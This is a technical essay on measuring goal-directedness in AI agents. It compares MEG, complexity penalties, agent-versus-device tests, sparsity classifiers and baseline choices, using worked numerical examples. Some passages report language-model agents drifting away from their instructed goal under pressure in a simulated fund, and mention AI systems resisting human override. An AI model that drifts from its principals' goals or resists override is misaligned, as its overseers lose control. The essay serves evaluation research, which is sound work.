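In their CliffWorld experiment, MacDermott and colleagues compared two sets of candidate goals. One contains only the environment's own reward, which is 10 in a goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The other is very large and contains every utility function over squares that a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units can represent. The researchers scored optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares, as well as policies that take a random action some of the time.

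| Policy | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, one goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, two goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, three goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, four goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.09 |

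The unknown-utility score in the first row is 34.3, but it should be at least 37.8, because larger classes provably give higher scores and a network of this size should easily represent the reward on a grid of 40 squares. The score is lower because the search for the best function can stop at a local peak, so a fitted network gives only a lower bound. The 34.3 is an average over several searches from random starting weights, with a spread of ±2.6, and the average search fell at least 3.5 nats short of the maximum.

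In the other rows, we can't tell how much the search missed. An evaluator who has a stated goal should score it separately and report the larger of the two results, which would be 37.8 here.

With four goal squares, the unknown-utility score is almost twice the known-utility one, mainly because the policy also fits the narrower goal of reaching only the nearest squares. Maps of where the policy spends its time confirm that it consistently aims for the same part of the goal region. (The known-utility score doesn't fall at every step, since it rises slightly from three squares to four.)

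Some of the gap could also be inflation, because a function that can give each of the 40 squares its own value can fit incidental habits, such as a preference for one of several equally good paths. The experiment doesn't distinguish such habits from a genuine narrower goal. An evaluator could check for inflation by scoring randomly written deterministic policies with the same network.

The gap is largest for the policy with 10% random actions, which scores 2.4 on the known goal and 26.1 on the best-fitting one. The only property of a policy that affects known-utility MEG is its average utility, so a policy that mostly behaves purposefully can still score low if a few of its mistakes lose a lot of utility. Suppose a system makes ten two-way choices and gets each one wrong 10% of the time. A mistake loses 100 units of utility at the first choice and 1 at each of the others, so the average loss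 is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9.

The most random policy with this average makes mistakes 6% of the time at the first choice and 49% of the time at the rest. This policy describes the system poorly, and the score is only 0.45 nats. A utility function that penalizes all ten mistakes equally would predict a 10% mistake rate at every choice and score 3.68 nats.

Something similar probably happens in CliffWorld, where a step in the cliff is much worse than an ordinary step. The neural network can fit a milder penalty for the cliff, which makes the occasional fall less surprising. If so, the fitted function describes the policy well but understates how bad the cliff is.

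### Goals about outcomes

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by leaving the system's actions out of the goal. For instance, a utility function may depend on where the mouse ends up, but not on which way it turned. This helps only if different behaviours can lead to the same outcome.

Suppose each of the ten choices has a piece of cheese on one side, and each turn leads into a different chamber. If the goal class contains every utility function over the chambers a mouse enters, one of those functions rewards exactly the chambers on the mouse's route. This is equivalent to rewarding its turns, so an aimless mouse with a fixed route gets the full 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats.

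If the goal can depend only on the total number of pieces, a mouse whose route happens to pass five pieces scores much lower. There are 252 such routes, and the best model gives each the same probability, so the score is ln 1,024 − ln 252 = 1.40 nats. Only one route collects all ten pieces, so a mouse that takes it still gets the full score.

| What the goal can depend on | Mouse that collects all ten pieces | Average over aimless mice |
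|---|---|---|
| Which chambers it enters | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Total number of pieces | 6.93 | 1.88 |
| Whether it gets any cheese at all | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The last variable, whether the mouse gets any cheese, is too coarse. All but one of the 1,024 routes lead to some cheese, so getting some is almost no evidence that the mouse wants it. Only the total, out of the three variables, distinguishes a mouse that seeks cheese from one that moves aimlessly.

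This dependence on granularity, to which Rajcic and Søgaard object, follows a rule. A finer outcome variable never gives a lower score than a coarser one that it determines. The rule is a special case of MacDermott and colleagues' pseudo-terminal goals theorem, as is their result about the mouse's cheese and weight. Let D be the system's decisions and T and S two sets of outcomes. Suppose that once we know S, learning D tells us nothing more about T. Then

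MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

In symbols, the proof replaces a goal about T with this goal about S:

u_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) × u_T(t)

For example, suppose a mouse gains weight with probability 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.2 if it doesn't. A goal that assigns 1 to gaining weight and 0 to not gaining it then becomes a goal that assigns 0.9 to getting the cheese and 0.2 to not getting it.

The name refers to means that look like ends. A mouse that wants only to gain weight will score at least as high for goal-directedness towards cheese as towards weight gain. The theorem guarantees this, so a higher score for cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake. To find out, an evaluator would have to break the link between cheese and weight and see what the mouse does.

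The condition on S is easy to violate. In the original corridor, where the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, the mouse's final position is a means of getting it. But a mouse that always gets the cheese finishes at each end half the time. No utility function of position alone predicts its moves, so it scores 0 for position and 0.69 for cheese. The theorem doesn't apply because getting the cheese also depends on where the cheese was, and the mouse's move carries information about that. If the evaluator adds the cheese's location to the mouse's position, the score rises to 0.69.

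When a system follows instructions, the evaluator also needs to include the instruction in the goal's variables. If someone tells a robot to go left on half the runs and right on the other half, and it always obeys, its final position looks random without that variable.

Leaving out actions excludes goals about conduct, such as never lying or writing only in French. For a language model, whose actions are the text it writes, the evaluator must define goals in terms of something beyond that text, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a customer accepts an offer.

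### Charging for complex goals

Another remedy, which MacDermott and colleagues mention, is to penalise complex utility functions. In the simplest version, if a class has N equally plausible goals, specifying one of them takes ln N nats, and the evaluator subtracts that amount from the score.

With 32 candidate goals, the penalty is ln 32 = 3.47 nats. In the example with ten choices, a goal that matches eight of them provides 1.93 nats of evidence, so its score after the penalty is −1.54. A goal that matches nine scores 0.21, and one that matches all ten scores 3.47, or odds of 32 to 1. Those odds seem about right, because an aimless policy has about a 3% chance of matching one of the 32 goals perfectly. If all 1,024 patterns are candidate goals, the penalty rises to 6.93 nats and exactly cancels the evidence from a perfect match.

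The same penalty applies to the true goal as to the false ones, so an evaluator with few observations may miss the true goal. This matters less with more observations, because evidence accumulates while the penalty stays fixed.

Goals are rarely equally plausible, and it would be natural to charge less for simple ones. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure called goal-directed intelligence, which compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of the behaviour that it explains. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

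K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + g

K is again the length in bits of the shortest program. The Solomonoff prior ζ₀ is a universal starting belief that favours simple environments, and D measures how far ζ departs from it. The beliefs need their own penalty because someone could otherwise justify any behaviour by supposing that the system expects disaster if it does anything else.

g is how many more bits it takes to describe the simplest policy that matches the system's performance than to state the system's goal and beliefs. Suppose the goal and beliefs take 100 bits together, and the simplest policy that does as well takes 5,000. Then g is at least 4,900. A meaningless list of turns that takes 5,000 bits to write down gets a g of about 0, because the utility function that makes it optimal is as long as the list. "Always go left" also gets about 0. A policy matches its own performance, so g can't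 exceed the policy's complexity, which is tiny in this case.

The measure also has a sensible property when the goal and beliefs stay the same. If one policy has a higher g than another, it must achieve a higher average utility. If its utility were equal or lower, anything that matched the second policy would also match the first. The second would then be at least as hard to match, so its g could not be lower.

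Its main weakness is that K ignores running time. A program that tries every possible plan and keeps the best is short. In a maze or a finite game with known rules, it plays perfectly and is barely longer than a statement of the goal and the rules, so even perfect play gets a g close to 0. At the other extreme, Xu and Rivera note that AIXI, which no computer can run, gets an infinite score under a later version of the measure. That version takes the largest gap in complexity over all utility functions and all universal computers. A concern similar to the first appears in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, where Kosoy describes it: some very agentic programs might score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are simple.

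Kosoy has also defined a version that penalizes computing time and memory as well as length, so an exhaustive search no longer counts as simple. But this version requires choosing how many bits to add for each second of computing. No program can calculate K in general, so the version without these extra penalties is more useful as a standard for judging other penalties than as a score.

### Goals against mechanical rules

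Orseau and colleagues use a computable penalty. To compare goal-seeking agents with devices that merely react, they average over many explanations of each kind, so explanations that fit badly lower the average.

The test system moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The goal class contains just four goals, one for each balloon. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. This gives 24 combinations, and a device can have any probabilities for its next move in each. The agent and device explanations start out equally likely.

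The experimenters moved the system along chosen paths and calculated, in nats, how surprising each path was under each of the two explanations. The explanation with the lower number is the better one.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon, in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
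| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Towards magenta, then to green (goal can't change) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Towards magenta, then to green (goal can change) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these verdicts match intuition. The slow trip to the blue balloon still counts as agent-like because the balloon is hard to reach, and simple reactions would be unlikely to get there. Random moves are about equally unlikely under both explanations, which leaves an 8% probability of an agent.

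The fifth and sixth rows use the same path and differ only in the goal class. The device explanation scores 28 nats higher when the system must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent explanation scores 34 nats higher when the goal may change. Orseau and colleagues set the probability of switching goals at step t to 1/(t + 1), so if a system never switches, allowing switches lowers the agent explanation's score by at most ln 101 = 4.6 nats over 100 steps.

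Orseau and colleagues admit that the system following the wall may seem to want to avoid walls, but argue that this impression fades once we see the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They may be correct, but avoiding walls wasn't among the four candidate goals, so the test shows that the system isn't after a balloon but not how a wall-avoiding goal would compare with the rule.

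When a method averages over candidate goals, enlarging the class can lower the score. On the straight path, the agent explanation leads by 6.85 nats. If the evaluator expanded the class from four goals to 4,000 equally weighted ones and none of the new goals fitted the path, the magenta goal would have a thousandth of its former weight. The lead would shrink by ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, leaving the two explanations roughly level. Unknown-utility MEG, by contrast, would stay the same or rise. An evaluator who wants a low score could therefore add poorly fitting goals if the method averages, or remove goals if it uses unknown-utility MEG.

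Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting every possible goal and device by its simplicity. If only program length counts, the devices include a general-purpose planner that can act on any goal it receives. Describing an agent as a device then adds only a fixed amount to the program's length, and the evidence for agency can never exceed that amount. If running time counts too, planning lowers a device's weight but not an agent's, and everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by, for instance, doubling the penalty for goals, but their argument doesn't single out a factor of two.

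### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a substitute for simplicity. A sparse reward function is much easier to generate than one of known complexity.

But sparsity is different from simplicity. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a simple goal that gives a reward at every moment, while a reward on three arbitrary squares is sparse but follows no pattern. In the example with ten choices, if the evaluator computes MEG only for goals that reward at most two chambers, an aimless mouse's score drops from 6.93 nats to 1.39. The score of the mouse that collects every piece of cheese drops by the same amount, because valuing cheese wherever it is means rewarding ten chambers.

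Sparsity also made little difference in some of Xu and Rivera's tests. They tried to train a classifier to distinguish policies made for sparse rewards from policies made for dense ones in small artificial worlds, but found that their classifiers and features weren't good enough. In worlds with random transitions, they drew 10,000 reward functions and found the best policy for each. No policy came up more than three times, and making the rewards sparser didn't concentrate the results on fewer policies. Nearly every policy in these worlds seems to be optimal for about as many reward functions as any other. This test is fairly weak, though, because there are more than a million possible policies, and 10,000 draws could easily miss one that is several times as likely as average.

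They had more success with language models. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from one random token per text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even when the models had been fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed models that had learned from ten tokens per text between the two kinds. This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect on a model's activations. The experiment didn't test whether models with sparser training also pursue goals more.

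### Predicting new choices

An evaluator can also choose the best-fitting goal on one part of the behaviour and score it on the rest. This removes the advantage from fitting by luck, however large the goal class is. For example, if the evaluator picks a pattern that matches the first five turns of an aimless policy, that pattern will match an average of 2.5 of the other five turns, which is no better than guessing.

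The evaluator must hold back new situations for testing, not just new runs, because a policy that repeats the same ten turns will agree with a tailor-made goal on every run. The candidate goals must also apply to the new situations. "Get the cheese" implies a turn at every choice, including ones the evaluator hasn't seen, but a utility function that lists the values of squares in one maze has no meaning in another. Evaluators therefore need to describe goals in terms that apply across mazes, such as cheese, distance or colour.

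If a goal fits the first set of choices perfectly, the best value of MEG's rationality parameter β is infinite, and the model predicts every later choice with certainty. A single wrong prediction then makes the score minus infinity. The evaluator can avoid this by capping β or by estimating it on a further set of choices.

Holding out data leaves fewer observations for finding the goal and for scoring it. Held-out scores can also be negative, which MEG never is. The method removes only goals that fit by accident. If a mouse always goes left out of habit, it will keep going left in new corridors, so the goal "be on the left" will still score well.

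### When the real goal is missing

Making the class smaller reduces inflation but increases the risk of leaving out the right goal. Suppose a mouse always goes to the warmer end of the corridor, and the cheese happens to be there 60% of the time. An evaluator who considers only goals about cheese will get a score of 0.02 nats. Adding goals about warmth would raise it to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low in such cases. They advise treating it as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide, so a low score doesn't prove that the system has no goal.

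Many evaluations of language models use the smallest possible set of candidate goals, containing only the goal in the prompt. Examples are the capability-conditioned score of Everitt and colleagues and the maze experiment of Arghal and colleagues. Because the evaluator fixes this goal before seeing any behaviour, a high score can't come from one of many candidates happening to fit, but a low score is hard to interpret.

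Suppose a model has to pick the taller of two blocks and may take up to four noisy measurements. It is right 50% of the time if it guesses, and 60%, 70%, 76% and 80% of the time after one, two, three and four measurements. The model stops after two, so its capability-conditioned score is (70 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.67. It may be using only part of its capability. Or it may be perfectly optimising a different goal, such as accuracy minus 7 percentage points for each measurement. Under that goal, stopping after two is optimal because the first two measurements add 10 points each and the third adds only 6.

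The score supports the claim that the model doesn't fully pursue the goal in its instructions, but not that it is only weakly goal-directed. To test for weak goal-directedness, an evaluator could add the cost-saving goal to the class and use a score based on prediction. If the evaluator has no particular cost in mind and tries ten, the class grows to 11 goals, and a fair penalty for choosing among them is ln 11 = 2.40 nats.

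High scores are ambiguous too. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses why AI systems might resist human override, points out that a good fit shows that some objective describes the behaviour, not that the objective is the system's own. A language model that pursues whatever goal its prompt contains will always score highly for that goal. An evaluator who tests only one prompt can't distinguish this model from one that would seek the same outcome whatever the prompt said.

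## Choosing the baseline policy that marks zero

Suppose a language model managing an investment fund is told to buy shares in low-emission companies, and it puts 90% of its budget into them. To turn this into a goal-directedness score, the evaluator has to decide what percentage counts as zero. There are at least five reasonable choices, shown here with invented figures and an upper reference of 100%.

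| Baseline policy | Share of budget in low-emission companies | Model's GD |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0% | 0.90 |
| Short rules picked at random, such as "buy the cheapest share" | 40% | 0.83 |
| Buying at random | 50% | 0.80 |
| The same model without the instruction | 70% | 0.67 |
| A simple heuristic, "buy renewable energy companies" | 80% | 0.50 |

The first score compares the model with leaving the money in the bank, and the last compares it with a rule simple enough to write down in a minute.

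### When the baseline can change a ranking

Raising the baseline lowers the score of every system whose return is below its upper reference, but it lowers some scores more than others. Suppose system A has a return of 70 and an upper reference of 80, while system B has a return of 85 and an upper reference of 100.

| Baseline return | GD of A | GD of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
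| 50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 68 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

A falls 10 points short of its upper reference and B falls 15 short, whatever the baseline. GD is 1 minus the ratio of this shortfall to the distance from the baseline to the upper reference. With a baseline of 0, that distance is 80 for A and 100 for B. B's shortfall is 1.5 times A's, but its distance is only 1.25 times A's, so A scores higher. Raising the baseline takes the same number of points off both distances, which shrinks A's by a larger proportion. The scores are equal at a baseline of 40, where the distances are 40 and 60, and B scores higher above that.

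The order can change only because the two systems have different upper references. If both have an upper reference of 100 in the same environment, A scores 0.70, 0.40 and 0.06 with baselines of 0, 50 and 68, and B scores 0.85, 0.70 and 0.53. B always scores higher, because subtracting the same number from both returns and dividing by the same positive number can't change their order. But raising the baseline changes the ratio of the scores. B's score is 1.2 times A's with a baseline of 0 and 8.5 times A's with a baseline of 68, so a claim that B is "eight times as goal-directed" would mostly reflect the choice of baseline.

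When scores are averaged over environments, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two systems, even if both are scored against the same references. Suppose the upper reference is 100 in each of two environments. System C gets 90 in the first and 60 in the second, and system D gets 75 and 80. If the baseline is 0 in both, C averages 0.75 and D 0.775. If the baseline is instead random play, which earns 50 in the first environment and 0 in the second, C averages 0.70 and D 0.65. The higher baseline halves the range in the first environment, where C does better, and so unintentionally doubles the weight of each point earned there.

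A baseline close to the upper reference also magnifies errors. An error of 2 points in A's return moves its score by 0.025 with a baseline of 0, but by 0.17 with a baseline of 68. Errors in the baseline matter too. A would score 0.29 if the true baseline were 66 rather than 68, and 0 if it were 70.

### Uniformly random actions

Random play is the usual baseline, and a sensible one when the evaluator knows little about the task. Anyone can simulate it, and it doesn't depend on the system under test, but it changes with how the evaluator lists the actions.

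Suppose the mouse in the corridor moves by pressing buttons, and someone adds a second "right" button that does the same thing as the first. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, MEG (the gain in prediction over uniform guessing) was 0.69 nats with two buttons. With three, uniform guessing gives each button a probability of 1/3. When the cheese is on the left, the best model gives "left" a probability of 1 and gains ln 3 = 1.10 nats. When it is on the right, the two "right" buttons are equivalent, so the best model gives each a probability of 1/2 and gains ln 1.5 = 0.41 nats. MEG is now the average of these gains, 0.75 nats.

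The mouse's score has risen even though it gets the same cheese as before. With 99 "right" buttons, the score would be 2.31. Dividing by the ceiling of ln n doesn't solve the problem, because the perfect mouse's score then drops from 100% of the ceiling to 68%. Merging actions that have the same effect works better, as does dividing by the highest score that any policy could get for that goal. MacDermott and colleagues note that MEG can depend on how finely the evaluator divides up the decisions.

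GD changes only if the duplicate changes the average return from random play. If the cheese is equally likely to be at either end, that return stays the same. If the cheese is on the right 80% of the time, a second "right" button raises random play's average return from 0 to 0.2, and the four-in-five mouse's score against perfect play falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

The list of actions is even more arbitrary for language models. It could contain every token, every valid command or every finished plan, and random tokens would hardly ever form a valid command. Everitt and colleagues define their baseline as uniformly random actions. But in the task of building the tallest possible two-block tower, their simulation stacks two randomly chosen blocks, so the baseline always finishes a tower.

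The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the score. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random ones average 15 cm together, and the two tallest of three average 16.25 cm. Suppose a model can measure blocks perfectly but builds towers that average 15.5 cm. Its GD is then 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. If the baseline were random commands that never completed a tower, and an unfinished tower counted as zero, the same model would score 15.5/16.25 = 0.95. The baseline of two random blocks seems better here, because building a tower shows that a model can follow the rules but not that it looks for tall blocks. The researchers also exclude runs in which the model doesn't finish, so they compare only completed towers. The score therefore leaves out any lack of effort that stops a model from finishing.

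### Doing nothing

Inaction is a natural baseline for measuring a system's effect on the world. In the corridor, a mouse that stays still never reaches the cheese, so its return is −1. If this baseline marks zero and perfect play marks one, the mouse that reaches the cheese four times in five scores 0.80, a random mouse scores 0.50, and a mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five scores 0.20. Since all three scores are positive, a positive score is no longer evidence that the mouse wants cheese.

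Some goals also call for inaction. If a system is told to leave a folder of files alone, doing nothing is the best policy, so the baseline equals the upper reference and GD is zero divided by zero. In other tasks, inaction is impossible or ambiguous. For a fund that already owns shares, "doing nothing" could mean keeping them or holding only cash.

### Simple rules

A heuristic baseline can help distinguish a goal from a habit. MEG subtracts the accuracy of uniform guessing, but an evaluator could subtract that of another prediction. For example, an agent might always run right in a game where the coin is always on the right. The goal of reaching the coin predicts its moves 0.69 nats better than uniform guessing, but only 0.05 nats better than the rule "it goes right 95% of the time".

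If the evaluator then puts the coin on the left in half of the levels, an agent that seeks the coin scores 1.52 nats relative to the rule, while an agent that always goes right scores −0.64. These results match intuition well, but MEG's guarantee that scores are never negative no longer holds.

A good heuristic may itself be goal-directed. If the baseline is the simple rule "move towards the cheese unless a wall is in the way", a system that follows this rule scores zero even though it seeks the cheese. The zero means only that the system is no better than a crude cheese-seeker. To avoid this, the evaluator can restrict the baseline to rules that don't mention the goal or anything that reveals where it is.

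An evaluator can average over many baseline policies instead of picking one, giving more weight to the simple ones. Suppose a world has 10 states and 4 actions, and "always take the first action" is optimal for one random reward function in 100,000. There are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible policies, so the sampling ratio against uniformly random policies is about 10, and the policy looks goal-based. If a simplicity-weighted baseline gives the same policy a probability of 1/32, the ratio is only 0.0003, and the policy no longer looks goal-based.

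Orseau and colleagues' mixture of mechanical rules is a baseline of this kind, and Xu and Rivera call it more elegant than their own uniform sampling. The evaluator should weight the goals by simplicity as well, or simple policies will nearly always count as mechanical. As with Kosoy's measure, even a very goal-directed policy may count as simple, because a short program can search for the best plan.

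### The same system without the goal or the pressure

An evaluator can also use a system's own behaviour as the baseline. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated fund. Each model had a goal, such as minimising emissions. In the baseline runs, it simply pursued that goal. In other runs, it also received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as profit.

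The researchers measured the share of the available budget that the model invested in line with its goal. Drift is the share in the baseline run minus the share under pressure, with negative differences counted as zero. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, is a drift of 0.2. They ran 20 pairs of simulations for each condition and averaged the results.

When the prompt stated only the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the model to ignore the competing goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every case.

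Zero is a good score on this scale, but it means only that a model did as well under pressure as without it. A model that puts 50% of the budget toward its goal in the baseline run and 45% under pressure has a drift of 0.05. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has four times the drift, although it follows its goal more closely than the first in both conditions. Evaluators who use this kind of baseline should therefore report both levels along with the difference.

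Counting negative differences as zero also pushes the average up. If a model doesn't drift at all, but the difference between paired runs varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, its measured average drift will be about 0.04. Arike and colleagues argue that only drift away from the goal is a safety concern, and they report that drift in the other direction was uncommon. That is a fair reason to focus on positive drift, but they could have averaged the differences first and then set a negative average to zero.

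In a second set of experiments, models first pursued profit as a means to their real goal, for up to 64 steps, and then had to switch back. These runs differ from the baseline in several ways, because the model now has a long history and a portfolio full of the wrong shares. The researchers tried to isolate the cause by changing one thing at a time:

- When they erased the history and kept the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase.
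- When they replaced the history with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift was much lower for most models.
- When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's own responses with random strings, drift rose with the number of such responses.

The model's past behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the length of the text or the state of the portfolio. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

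Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 of these runs, though it sometimes failed to sell them after the longest first phase. The test can't distinguish a system that already scores zero from a better one, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their environment to compare future frontier models.

Removing the instruction, rather than the pressure, gives a baseline for measuring how much the instruction matters. But if the fund manager in the opening example would put 90% into low-emission companies without being asked, it scores zero against this baseline, however strongly it prefers them. The method also doesn't work for goals that a system acquired in training, because there is no instruction to remove. An untrained copy of the network could serve as the baseline instead, but it would lack the system's skills as well as its goal.

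### What Xu and Rivera's classifiers detect

The sampling ratio compares two ways of generating policies, with the less goal-based one as the baseline. Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier, which can use any difference between the two sets of policies to tell them apart. The choice of baseline therefore affects both what the score measures and its neutral point.

The experiment used 10,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Every action had a fixed result, and in every state at least one action left the state unchanged. Half of the problems were paired with their optimal policy, and the other half with a policy picked at random. A logistic regression classifier and a small neural network were then trained to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones.

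The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed put, followed by the number of states it could reach directly from those it visited, and then by how long it took to enter a repeating loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and the neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies that stayed put less and could directly reach more states looked more goal-based.

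This makes sense, because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal one stays only where staying brings more reward than moving on. Xu and Rivera connect this result to earlier work suggesting that optimal policies tend to keep their options open. But a policy that wandered around for no reason would also rarely stay put. The signal also depends on the environments, and classifiers were harder to train in those with random transitions.

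They also tested classifiers in Taxi, a small game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. They trained 50 policies on random rewards in every state and 50 on random rewards in 1% of states, and the classifiers learned to separate the two groups. When given policies trained on the game's real reward, the classifiers firmly grouped them with the policies trained on rewards in every state.

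The baseline determines whether that score is high or low. Dense rewards count as more goal-based than a random policy but less goal-based than sparse rewards. A taxi that reliably delivers its passengers therefore scores high when the alternative is a random policy and near zero when it is sparse rewards. Xu and Rivera suggest that the second score is low because the taxi earns its delivery reward only once, while a policy with a few rewarded states can return to them repeatedly.

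Further tests confirm that the classifiers' ratings depend little on where the taxi goes. The researchers changed 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the policy's rating stayed about the same. They then swapped every action with its neighbour on the numbered list, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west but still stayed put in the same states. Again, the rating didn't change. They conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy keeps the taxi in place, and they call the Taxi results inconclusive.

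Direct preference optimisation updates a model once per text. The classifier that distinguished sparsely trained copies of Llama-2-7B from densely trained ones labelled a model trained this way as sparse about 66% of the time. But learning from one token per text also means learning from far fewer tokens overall, so the classifier may be detecting the amount of training rather than its sparsity. Training the sparse copies until they had learned from as many tokens as the dense ones would help distinguish these explanations.

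| Comparison | What the classifier seems to detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies against random ones, small worlds | How rarely the policy stays put, and how many states it keeps within reach |
| Sparse against dense rewards, small worlds | Very little, since the features weren't good enough |
| Sparse against dense rewards, Taxi | How often the taxi stays where it is |
| Sparse against dense training, Llama-2-7B | The density of the training signal, or perhaps the amount of training |

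A baseline can also be too easy to beat. If the classifier is almost certain that a policy isn't random, a change in its estimate from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the score from 999 to 9,999. Xu and Rivera propose multiplying the ratios from two easier comparisons. If a policy is 20 times as likely under dense rewards as under random choice, and 50 times as likely under sparse rewards as under dense ones, it is 1,000 times as likely under sparse rewards as under random choice. Neither classifier has to give a probability above 0.981, but errors in the two ratios also multiply.

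### Optimisation power

An older proposal, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), defines the baseline over outcomes instead of actions. The evaluator ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one, and takes the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal, so a smaller fraction gives a higher score. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes gives log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

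Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system didn't act or took some default action. A score of two bits then means that the default had a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well. One reader objected by imagining two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first is no harder than pressing the second, but it earns an enormous score if the default is a random world and only 1 bit if the default is a random button. The same reader called finding the right default distribution "the entire problem", which seems close to the truth.

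The default policy, random play, doesn't score zero on this measure. In the corridor, it gets the cheese half the time. Getting the cheese therefore earns 1 bit, and missing it earns 0 bits, so random play averages half a bit.

Another problem, raised in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser if any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. This is true even though the outcome had only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising by default, because evidence for a hypothesis depends on what that hypothesis predicts as well as on how badly the alternative does. MEG compares two predictions, but it allows for any level of competence. If we knew that real cheese-seekers succeed at least 95% of the time, a mouse that succeeds 60% of the time would probably not be one, but MEG would still give it 0.02 nats.

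MacDermott and a co-author followed up in 2023 by asking what a better measure would have to satisfy. They listed six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the inputs lead to small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
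5. Higher expected utility always gives a higher score.
6. If a coin flip decides between two ways of acting, the score is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

They proved that any measure with all six properties is expected utility on a different scale. The sixth property makes the score an average of values attached to individual outcomes. The fifth requires these values to rank every gamble as the utility function does, so they must equal the utilities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The fourth fixes the constant so that the default scores zero. Only the multiplier remains open, and it can depend on the default and the utility function but not on what the system does.

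In a single environment with a shared upper reference, GD has exactly this form when reward and utility coincide, because it is then the return rescaled so that the baseline is zero and the upper reference is one. GD with a separate upper reference for each system doesn't have this form, because two systems with the same outcomes can get different scores. MEG violates the sixth requirement. If a coin flip decides whether the mouse plays perfectly (0.69 nats) or randomly (0 nats), the mouse succeeds 75% of the time and scores 0.13 nats rather than the average of the two scores, 0.35. MEG also violates the fifth requirement, because its score rises as performance falls further below the random level.

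MacDermott and the co-author had hoped for something that would do more than repeat expected utility, so they considered dropping a requirement. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the sixth. In Garrabrant's measure, a system's score is the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve a result at least as good as the system's. Disturbing the world without improving the result therefore earns nothing. In symbols, if p is the default distribution and q any distribution with at least the system's expected utility, the score is

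minimum over q of Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

If the system does worse than the default, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change that would raise the result to the default's level.

For the four-in-five mouse, the default gives cheese and no cheese a probability of 0.5 each, and the smallest sufficient change is to 0.8 and 0.2. The score is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives MEG's score of 0.19. The order matters most for a perfect mouse, which scores infinity under Garrabrant's measure because the default often misses the cheese and the mouse never does. A mouse that avoids the cheese four times in five scores −0.19. Unlike MEG, Garrabrant's measure therefore separates seeking from avoiding, but the evaluator still has to supply the default distribution.

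### Rules for choosing

The baseline should depend on the claim that the score is meant to support. For a claim that a system does better than chance, the baseline should be random actions. For a claim that it does more than follow a habit, it should be the best simple rule that doesn't refer to the goal. For a claim about the effect of an instruction, it should be the same system without the instruction, and for a claim about the system's effect on the world, it should be doing nothing. If the claim is vague, random actions are a good default because other evaluators can reproduce them.

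When the baseline is random play, evaluators should list only valid actions, merge those that have the same effect, and publish the list. When they compare a system with itself, they should change one thing at a time and keep negative differences.

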